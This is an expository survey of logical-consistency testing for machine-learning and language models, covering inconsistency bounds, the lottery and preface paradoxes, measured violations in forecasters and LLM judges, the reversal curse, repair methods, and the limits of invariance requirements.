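If the model must answer every question with "yes" or "no", three answers are always enough to expose an inconsistency in first-order logic. Suppose it accepts p₁, p₂ and p₃ but denies "p₁ and p₂ and p₃". A tester can then ask about "p₁ and p₂". Either reply produces three inconsistent answers, because "no" conflicts with the model's acceptance of p₁ and p₂, and "yes" conflicts with its acceptance of p₃ and its denial of the full conjunction.

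The same method works for any inconsistent set of answers:

1. By compactness, some finite number of the answers are already inconsistent.
2. For each statement the model denies, the tester asks about its negation. If the model denies that too, two answers conflict. Otherwise the tester uses the accepted negation.
3. The tester joins the accepted statements with "and", one at a time, and asks about each longer statement.
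4. If the model rejects one of these, that answer conflicts with its acceptance of the previous statement and of the one just added. If it accepts them all, it has accepted a contradiction, and that one answer is enough.

The conflict among the four probabilities also reduces to a conflict among three. Suppose we ask the model for the probability of "A and not B". This should be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 given its answers for A and "A and B", but 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 given its answers for B and "A or B". Any answer therefore conflicts with at least one of these pairs.

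A tester can shorten long cycles of preferences in the same way. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, the tester asks it to compare A with C. A, B and C form a cycle if it prefers C, and A, C and D form one if it prefers A.

The smallest k therefore depends on whether the model can decline to answer and whether the tester can ask more questions. An auditor who has only a log of past answers may need a hundred of them to show one contradiction. A tester who can still query the model may have to ask many questions to find a contradiction, but then needs at most three of the answers to show it.

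### What the logic takes for granted

A contradiction between answers counts against a model only if the answers are claims about the world. If one prompt asks for the defence lawyer's closing speech and another for the prosecutor's, the two texts should disagree. Random sampling also complicates the test, as it does with rewordings. If a model says "yes" to a statement with probability 0.6 and to its negation with probability 0.4, these probabilities obey the laws of probability, but independently sampled answers contradict each other 48 per cent of the time.

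As with rewordings, the queries must share a context. A model that compares essays might prefer A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C has better examples. If the prompt asks only which essay is better, each verdict may be reasonable by some standard. The cycle is a clear fault only if the tester states the same standard in every query. Within a single conversation, each query's input includes the earlier questions and answers, so the context changes with every turn.

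Finally, the tester has to translate the words into the right logical form. "A or B" often means that exactly one of the two is true. On that reading, the four probabilities still conflict, but the probability of "A or B" should be 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the model's 0.7 is too high instead of too low. The bets above then no longer guarantee a loss, because if A and B are both true, the ticket on "A or B" pays nothing and the model gains 90 cents.

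A question can also look like the negation of another when it is not. If Ann has never smoked, many people would answer "no" to both "Has Ann stopped smoking?" and "Does Ann still smoke?", even though the two answers seem contradictory. A tester can avoid disputes over whether answers are consistent by publishing the intended logical form of each question before running the model, and by wording the questions to match, for example "A or B, or both".

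### Asking everything in one prompt

A tester could instead ask for all four probabilities in one prompt. If the model replies with 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, that single run shows the violation, so the addition law becomes a 1-safety property. The four answers also share a context by design.

Putting all the questions in one prompt resembles self-composition, except that self-composition runs the copies separately. In a joint prompt, each answer can depend on all the questions and on the answers already written, so the model can give three probabilities and calculate the fourth from them. A model may therefore pass the joint test and still fail when the questions are asked separately.

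Two joint replies can also conflict with each other. Suppose a model gives the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" as 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 for one prompt, and as 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 for a reworded version. Both replies obey the addition law. But combining "A and B" from the first reply with "A or B" from the second gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, which violates it. Joint prompts are useful when one person needs a set of answers that fit together, such as a forecast with several parts. Separate queries are the better test for a service that answers different people's questions one at a time.

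### The lottery and the preface

So far, an inconsistency has counted as a fault, but two paradoxes described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* suggest that a reasonable speaker may accept statements that cannot all be true. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the first, the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose it is reasonable to accept any statement with a probability of at least 0.99, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so it is reasonable to accept "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on up to 100. It is also reasonable to accept that not all of them lose. These 101 statements have the same form as the example with the lamps.

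A model that gives these answers scores higher than any consistent model does on average. It always gets 100 of the 101 questions right, because it errs only about the winning ticket. A consistent model does best by naming one ticket as the winner. It then gets all 101 questions right with probability 0.01 and two wrong otherwise, for an average of 99.02 correct answers.

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965, using the example of a mathematics textbook whose author, Raymond Wilder, apologised in the preface for its errors. Wilder had reason to believe each statement in the book and also to believe that at least one was false. If a language model gives 1,000 answers, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. When asked whether any of its answers are wrong, it should say "yes", but that is inconsistent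 with the 1,000 answers taken together. To be consistent, it would have to say "no" or withdraw answers that are very probably right.

Kyburg concluded that people can reasonably accept statements that cannot all be true, and he rejected the principle that anyone who reasonably believes p and reasonably believes q may also believe "p and q". *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) holds that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements unless they know it is inconsistent. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria to decide when to keep them.

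The usual reply is to ask for probabilities instead of "yes" or "no". In the lottery, a model can give each ticket a 0.99 probability of losing and "all the tickets lose" a probability of 0 without breaking any probability law. It can also give each of its 1,000 answers a probability of 0.99 and "at least one answer is wrong" a probability close to 1. Obeying the probability laws is still a strict requirement, because the model's probabilities for combined statements must be consistent with its other probabilities.

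Probabilities also show when an inconsistency between accepted statements is excusable. If k statements cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. If the model accepts only statements with a probability of at least t, each is false with a probability of at most 1 − t, so

k · (1 − t) ≥ 1, and therefore k ≥ 1/(1 − t).

With an acceptance threshold of t = 0.99, it takes at least 100 accepted statements to produce an inconsistency if their probabilities are coherent. If three of a model's answers contradict one another, at least one must have a probability of two-thirds or less, so the lottery paradox does not justify the contradiction when the model claims to be 99 per cent sure of each answer. This fits a defence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on Kyburg's behalf, that inconsistency is tolerable only when it is spread over many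 statements. It is therefore reasonable to require consistency among small sets of yes-or-no questions, and the limit on the size of these sets depends on how sure the model must be before it accepts a statement.

The reply does not work for logic and mathematics, because the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. The same encyclopedia article describes a student who has to pick 100 truths from a list of logical truths and contradictions, and who believes that at least one pick is wrong. If all the picks are right, this belief is a contradiction. Giving each pick a probability of 0.99 does not help, since any logical truth among them should have a probability of 1. A model that gives a logical truth a probability of 0.9 breaks the laws of probability with a single answer, even if nine out of ten statements it gives that probability are true.

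## Measured inconsistency across queries, and attempts to repair it

The lottery paradox is an excuse for a contradiction only when the contradiction is spread over many answers. Most tests of real models check for contradictions among just two to four answers, often to questions whose right answers nobody knows.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) first tested chess programs, which play too well for people to check their evaluations of difficult positions. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it does not affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. It should also stay the same if the two sides exchange positions, or after a player makes the only legal move. Making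 the move that Leela recommends should barely change the rating. All four relations have k = 2. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Change | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Making the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Making the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
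| Exchanging the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but in one game between masters, Leela rated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent, recommended a move, and then rated the chance at 0 after that move. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used an algorithm to look for boards that produced large differences, instead of choosing boards at random. In its first run, the algorithm raised the share of differences above 0.75 from 0.01 to 0.09 per cent, but lowered the share above 0.05 from 15.0 to 8.9 per cent.

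They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events, and scored each violation from 0 to 1. These are the shares of tests with a score above 0.2:

| Relation | k | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | 2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in one direction over time | 2 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
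| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 4 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was more consistent on every relation, but improved least on Bayes' rule. The table's rows are not comparable because the relations are scored differently. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a violation, while for negation the gap must exceed 0.2. For quantities over time, the score depends on how well the order of five forecasts matches the order of the years. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years scores only 0.05, which is too low to count, so the table leaves out many real violations.

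In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to copies of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, it violated monotonicity, a 2-safety property, by refusing bail to a suspect but granting it to a copy with a worse record.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these separate scores with a single measure for ten relations, all with k between 2 and 4. This measure is the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. At fixed prices, the bookmaker could make this profit as large as they liked by raising the stakes, so the measure has prices move as the bookmaker trades. Moving the price of a statement from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

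Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another.

1. The bookmaker moves both prices to the same value p.
2. If the event happens, the profit is ln(p/0.7) + ln(p/0.4). If it does not, the profit is ln((1 − p)/0.3) + ln((1 − p)/0.6).
3. The first profit rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal.
4. There, the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the average of the log-odds of the two forecasts. These are 0.847 and −0.405, so the average is 0.221 and p = 0.555.
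5. The profit is then 0.095 whether or not the event happens.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit reaches 0.01, which is about the profit from assigning a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off from 1 by 0.1, but they yield a profit of 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

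Models with lower guaranteed profits also tended to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation between guaranteed profit and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts, was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions from news articles. The rule P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) gave the highest correlation on the market questions, 0.92, while negation gave −0.36 on the news questions. But a model's error rate on an ordinary exam benchmark also correlated with its forecasting error, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Much of the link may therefore arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues partly concede.

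The early reasoning model o1-mini was not reliably more consistent than GPT-4o-mini. On news questions, it violated seven of the ten relations more often, including paraphrase (53 against 27 per cent of tests) and negation (52 against 43 per cent). It violated the other three less often, including the rule above for P(A and B) (66 against 88 per cent).

### Forecasters in 2026

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models with fixed prices and a limit of one dollar on the total stake. Under this limit, the model in the earlier example, which lost 10 cents on four one-dollar tickets, loses 2.5 cents per dollar. This loss per dollar also equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single answer.

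Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. There were 14 such questions, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would therefore require changing at least one answer by about 20 percentage points on average. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models again tended to be more accurate.

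Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent on harder sets of questions. Adding questions about two stocks together raised its guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than its average on the basic questions. Adding a news headline to the prompt also raised it, and irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. The models sampled their answers at random where the provider allowed it, so part of the incoherence may be noise.

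*Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites an audit of Jev, a closed model that answers questions of fixed types. The guaranteed loss was 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open models without special training.

GPT-4's forecasts were less inconsistent than GPT-3.5-turbo's, most clearly for negation and least for Bayes' rule. Later evidence does not establish that inconsistency fell further, because Andrews and Sarkar used different questions and a different measure from the 2023 and 2024 tests. The hundredfold difference between their models also makes any general statement about "current models" doubtful.

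### Facts joined by "and", "or" and "not"

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' verdicts on simple facts agree with their verdicts on negations and combinations of those facts. Checking a negation compares two queries, so k is 2, and checking "p and q" or "p or q" compares three, so k is 3. The models did poorly on complex combinations.

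The test of negation replaces part of a true fact with something false, so it is not quite a test of logic. Suppose Ann was born in Oslo, and the model rejects both "Ann was born in Oslo" and "Ann was born in Rome". The first answer is wrong, but the two answers are consistent, since Ann could have been born in Paris. The tester has to know where Ann was born to find the fault, whereas rejecting both "Ann was born in Oslo" and "Ann was not born in Oslo" is a fault wherever she was born.

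### Judges whose preferences form a cycle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in a judge's preferences among three responses, so k is 3. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts to reduce position bias. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0 per cent of instructions led to a cycle when the three competing models clearly differed in quality, and 8.5 per cent when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent in every case. A judge that decided each comparison by tossing a coin would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure.

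*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared two judges that are now old, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that GPT-4o, the stronger judge, was also more consistent.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained, but the ranking of the models still depended on which one served as the common opponent. They therefore had every model compete with every other and fitted one strength score per model to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. For 20 models, this takes 190 pairings instead of 19. The resulting ranking is consistent, but the judge's individual verdicts still contain cycles. A judge that gives each response its own fixed score cannot produce cycles, because numbers are ordered.

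### The reversal curse

If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often learn such a fact in only one direction. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 wordings of each. For facts that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0 per cent in the trained direction and 0.0 per cent in reverse.

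GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When given the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time.

This is probably not a failure of logical consistency. A model that names Tom Cruise's mother and then says it does not know who her son is has not contradicted itself. If it names someone else, both answers can still be true, because she could have two sons. A 2-safety property could require the model to name Tom Cruise in reply, but this would require the model to draw a conclusion as well as avoid a contradiction.

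The models also had no difficulty with the inference itself. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 can reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. They call the link to logical deduction a simplification, because a model trained to predict what people write might have made the deduction without writing it down.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to how models learn. GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, these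 models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way. These results suggest that the curse is mainly a fault in how models store facts.

### Stored beliefs and a constraint solver

One way to repair contradictions is to leave the model alone and correct its answers afterwards. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) covers two such systems, BeliefBank and ConCoRD. BeliefBank works as follows:

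1. A program asks the model about many statements and stores each answer with a confidence.
2. People supply rules that link the statements, such as "if something is a bird, it lays eggs", and each rule has a weight.
3. A solver looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" with the lowest cost, where overruling an answer costs its confidence and breaking a rule costs its weight.
4. The program adds relevant stored answers to later prompts, so that they can influence new answers.

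Suppose the model accepts "an albatross is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and denies "an albatross lays eggs" with confidence 0.6, and the rule that birds lay eggs has weight 1. Keeping both answers incurs a penalty of 1, overruling the first incurs 0.9, and overruling the second incurs 0.6. The solver therefore concludes that an albatross lays eggs. If the confidences were swapped, it would conclude that an albatross is not a bird, which would be just as consistent but wrong. This repair improves accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

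ConCoRD starts with several candidate answers to each question. A second model estimates which candidates support or contradict one another, and a solver picks the best combination. Nobody has to write rules, but the second model's mistakes about entailment can cause wrong corrections.

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neurosymbolic Integration* (2025) points out that such systems need a solver every time someone uses the model. A simple program is enough to enforce a single relation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) asks a model to label a statement and its negation as true, false or unknown given some premises, and forces the final labels to be consistent. If one is labelled "true", the other must be "false", and if one is "unknown", the other must be too.

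### Moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set

Probabilities can be adjusted slightly instead of being overruled, as could be done with the earlier forecasts of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for "A and B" and 0.7 for "A or B".

1. The first two add up to 1.1 and the last two to 1.0, but the addition law requires equal sums.
2. To close the gap of 0.1 with the smallest changes, we move each of the four numbers by 0.1/4 = 0.025.
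3. We lower the first two and raise the last two, which gives 0.575, 0.475, 0.325 and 0.725. Both sums are now 1.05.
4. These numbers give "only A" a probability of 0.25, "only B" 0.15, "both" 0.325 and "neither" 0.275. None is negative and they add up to 1, so the new forecasts are coherent.

The adjustment improves total accuracy whatever happens. The sum of the four squared errors falls by 0.0025 in each of the four possible outcomes. If A and B both turn out true, for example, it falls from 0.99 to 0.9875. But the gain is tiny, and it is guaranteed only for the four forecasts taken together. If A is true, the forecast for A gets worse, moving from 0.6 to 0.575.

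Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that has this limitation. For each question, it generates logically related questions and asks a base model to forecast the original and the related ones. It then adjusts these forecasts with the logarithmic method above and returns only the adjusted forecast for the original question. It can repeat the process on its own adjusted forecasts. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds. "Total probability" is the rule that P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B).

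| Relation used for the adjustment | Violations of that relation | Violations of the limits on P(A and B) | Average profit, all ten relations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 65% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 12% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 27% → 20% | 5% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment reduced violations of the relation it targeted, but adjusting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. Adjusting for total probability lowered the average profit and slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor consistency on other relations improved reliably. Covering all ten relations would take 49 model calls per question in one round, and they estimate that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

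One round of combining answers does not guarantee consistency, even on the chosen relation. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for its rewording and 0.7 for a rewording of that rewording. The system combines 0.5 with 0.6 to answer the question, and 0.6 with 0.7 to answer its rewording. The resulting answers are about 0.55 and 0.65, which are as far apart as the base model's.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) objects that a purely numerical adjustment can weaken a good forecast to support a bad one. For example, one political forecast may rest on how a party nominates its candidate, and a related one on the economy and the polls. The paper proposes having the model reason over both sets of evidence and then produce a single coherent view.

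### Prompting and training for consistency

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and violations of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. Asking the model to first rewrite each question in a standard form did not even improve consistency under paraphrase.

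Training can build a relation into the weights, so no solver is needed afterwards. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this with a semantic loss, a penalty that depends on how probable it is that the model's answers satisfy a rule. Suppose the rule is that if an albatross is a bird, it lays eggs, and the model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross lays eggs" 0.6. If we treat the answers as independent, they break the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and satisfy it with probability 0.64. The penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Training can lower it by raising the second probability or lowering the first, so the penalty alone does not make the answers true, and the model also needs some known facts to learn from. The paper reports that a model trained on incomplete facts could then judge new facts while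 staying consistent with the old ones.

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned models on fact-checking questions, which raised the models' logical consistency by 14 per cent on average. The improvement carried over to complex facts that were not in the training data. This result is more encouraging than that of the prompting experiment, but the new facts used the same kinds of logical combination, so it does not show that training on one relation improves consistency on another.

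*ELSPR* (2025) removes preferences that form cycles from the training data for judges. Earlier attempts with six different prompts had helped little. This method relies on the remaining preferences being better, since a judge that always prefers the longer response also has no cycles.

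## What a consistent model can still get wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer response gives consistent verdicts, and a constant model, which gives the same output for every input, passes even more tests. The constant model meets every requirement whose output relation accepts equal outputs, including robustness, monotonicity, and invariance under rewording and reordering. On a connected domain, only constant classifiers satisfy naive global robustness.

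Requirements that link different questions can rule it out. A model that always says "yes" accepts both a statement and its negation. A judge that always picks the response shown first prefers A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees the pairs in those orders. For forecasts, the verdict depends on the rule and on the constant. If a model gives every question the probability c, the rules of the forecasting tests become equations in c:

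| Rule | Condition on c | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording does not change the forecast | c = c | holds | holds | holds |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 2c = 1 | fails | holds | fails |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | c = 2c − c | holds | holds | holds |
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | c² = c | holds | fails | holds |
| P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B) | c = 2c² | holds | holds | fails |

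A constant forecast c satisfies the negation rule only if c = 0.5, and the product rule in the fourth row only if c is 0 or 1, so no constant forecast satisfies both. An ignorant forecaster can still satisfy the rules. For example, a program that treats every basic statement as false, and works out "and", "or" and "not" from there, is always consistent, but it labels "Paris is in France" as false. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the rules don't guarantee this.

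### Ignoring changes that matter

The constant model is an extreme case of excessive invariance, in which the right answer changes but the model's output does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using an invertible classifier, a network that can also run backwards to reconstruct its input. For each photograph, the network computes 1,000 class logits and many other values that don't affect the classification. They combined the logits of one photograph with the unused values of a photograph of something else, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as standard networks of the time, and an approximate version of the attack also worked on one of those networks.

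Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use more features once it has found enough to classify the training data. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, and its position revealed the class. Their network made no errors on the training images, but misclassified 57 per cent of test digits without the pixel. A loss that penalises class information in the values the network does not use for classification reduced this to 35 per cent.

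The reconstructed photographs can be any distance from the originals, so they say nothing about robustness within ε. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same failure inside the permitted distance. Starting from a correctly classified input x, they sought an input x* such that

- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,
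- people assign x* to a different class from x, and
- the model gives both the same class.

A classifier that is locally robust at x assigns the same class to every input within ε of x, so it must misclassify any of those inputs that people assign to a different class.

To find changes within ε that make people see a different digit, a program took a digit from MNIST, searched for the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of raters agreed on a new label. With ε set to an L∞ distance of 0.4, 37 of the program's 100 alterations succeeded, compared with 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

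Tramèr and colleagues then tested a second kind of guarantee on the same images. Other researchers had proved that a classifier keeps the correct label for 87 per cent of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, this classifier gave the original label for 96 per cent of them but agreed with the human raters on only 63 per cent. It agreed with the raters on 12 per cent of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier keeps the original label, which no longer describes many of these images.

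### Smaller distances and other tasks

A distance of 0.4 is large for digits, since a change of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Even a much smaller ε seems too large for some photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines a common benchmark of small colour photographs, where the limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. Attacks within this limit fooled the team's best model on 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. Excluding these raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, though the exact count is uncertain with so few raters.

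Training on both kinds of altered image helps somewhat. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network on MNIST and tested it on 100 images of each kind:

| Training | Right when the true label stays the same | Right when the true label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adds images whose label stays the same | 88.9% | 57.9% |
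| Adds both kinds of image | 79.0% | 71.0% |

These experiments rely on people to say when a label has changed. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) avoid this by using a task with provable answers. Given a road map with a cost for each road, the model must find the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. A road is left out exactly when it is the most expensive on some loop. If a new map is attached by a single road, no loop can include that road, so the answer for every original road stays the same. Attaching the new map by two roads creates new loops and can remove one original road from the tree.

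Dong and Qin trained a transformer to ignore attachments by a single road. Violations fell from 2.9 per cent of pairs to between 0.5 and 2.0 per cent, depending on the training method, but the model also began to ignore some attachments that mattered. When two roads joined the maps and pushed an original road out, the model changed its prediction for that road in 97.6 per cent of cases before the training but in only 66 to 79 per cent afterwards. It still responded to over 99 per cent of relevant cost changes within the original map, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the loss.

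This trade-off is avoidable on this task. Dong and Qin took a model without the invariance training and ran it separately on each part of the map that stays connected when any one town is removed. This eliminated every observed violation, and the model responded to 98.1 per cent of the two-road attachments. The method requires knowing how the task breaks into parts, which nobody knows for most language tasks.

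Language models can also ignore changes that matter. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gave six models altered versions of 50 well-known programming problems. When the problem's name remained, the models solved 85 per cent of versions with much of the text deleted, but they adapted to only 54 per cent of versions in which changed words altered the task. They probably recognised the name and solved the familiar problem.

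### Requiring outputs to differ

Testers can add sensitivity requirements of the form f(a) ≠ f(b), where a and b are two specific inputs with different right answers. For example, a could be "Is it safe to drink wine with these painkillers?" and b could be "Is it legal to drink wine with these painkillers?" Every constant model fails such a requirement. Each requirement is a 2-safety property because equal answers to a and b prove a violation.

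It is tempting to ask only that the model respond to something:

there are inputs x and y such that f(x) ≠ f(y).

On an unlimited domain, the requirement that a model give different outputs for at least two inputs is not a k-safety property for any k. However many equal outputs a tester collects, the next input might produce a different one. For the same reason, requiring that every question have some edit that changes the answer is not k-safety either. For a few runs to be able to refute the requirement, someone has to specify which two inputs must produce different outputs.

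A model can also satisfy the requirement that two outputs differ while getting both wrong, as when a classifier calls a cat "dog" and a dog "cat". If the tester knows the labels and requires both answers to be correct, one wrong answer is enough to show a violation, so the smallest k drops to 1.

Contrast sets are a useful source of named pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines one as a sample of inputs close to a given input, each with its own correct label. A model is contrast-consistent on the set if it gets every member right. On a pair with opposite labels, a constant model gets 50 per cent accuracy but never gets the whole pair right. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) scores whole pairs this way to test whether models can distinguish posts that use a misogynistic slur from posts that mention or condemn it.

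People can also disagree about these pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that native speakers may not share the contrast a pair of sentences is supposed to show. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged which edits to accept, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, depending on the kind of edit.

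Training for consistency can encourage constant outputs too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the general objective as the average distance between a model's outputs for variants of the same input, which is zero for a constant model. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) holds one of the two outputs being compared fixed at each training step to discourage the model from giving every answer the same probability. But a model that gives every answer the same probability still incurs no consistency penalty, so the method also depends on its separate reward for correct answers.

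### Three meanings of "consistent"

People who ask for a consistent model may want stable outputs, stable reasons or one coherent view of the world. Suppose a bank describes Ann's loan application to a language model in two wordings, and the model recommends refusal both times. In one reply it explains that her debts are too high, and in the other that they are low but she changed jobs too recently. The recommendation is stable, but the reasons are not, and the two claims about her debts cannot both be true.

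The two runs satisfy paraphrase invariance if f(x) is only the recommendation, but violate it if f(x) includes the explanation. Even with the explanation included, the requirement covers only what the model writes, which may not be what caused the recommendation. A tester could compare the network's internal values instead, but different computations can be equally sound, just as a theorem can have two correct proofs. A coherent view of the world requires all the model's answers to be jointly consistent. If the model may decline questions, this joint consistency is not a k-safety property for any fixed k.

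Stable output can even be a sign of incoherence. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) studies methods that change individual facts in a trained model. After researchers edited models to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The models did the same when the edit specified that her mother tongue was *not* English.

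### Finding errors without labels

The strongest reason to test relations is that the tests can expose errors when nobody knows the right answers. They also give a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair have the same correct answer and no question appears twice. If the answers differ in 120 pairs, at least 120 of the 2,000 answers (6 per cent) are wrong. In general, the error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. Agreement gives no upper limit on the error rate, because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

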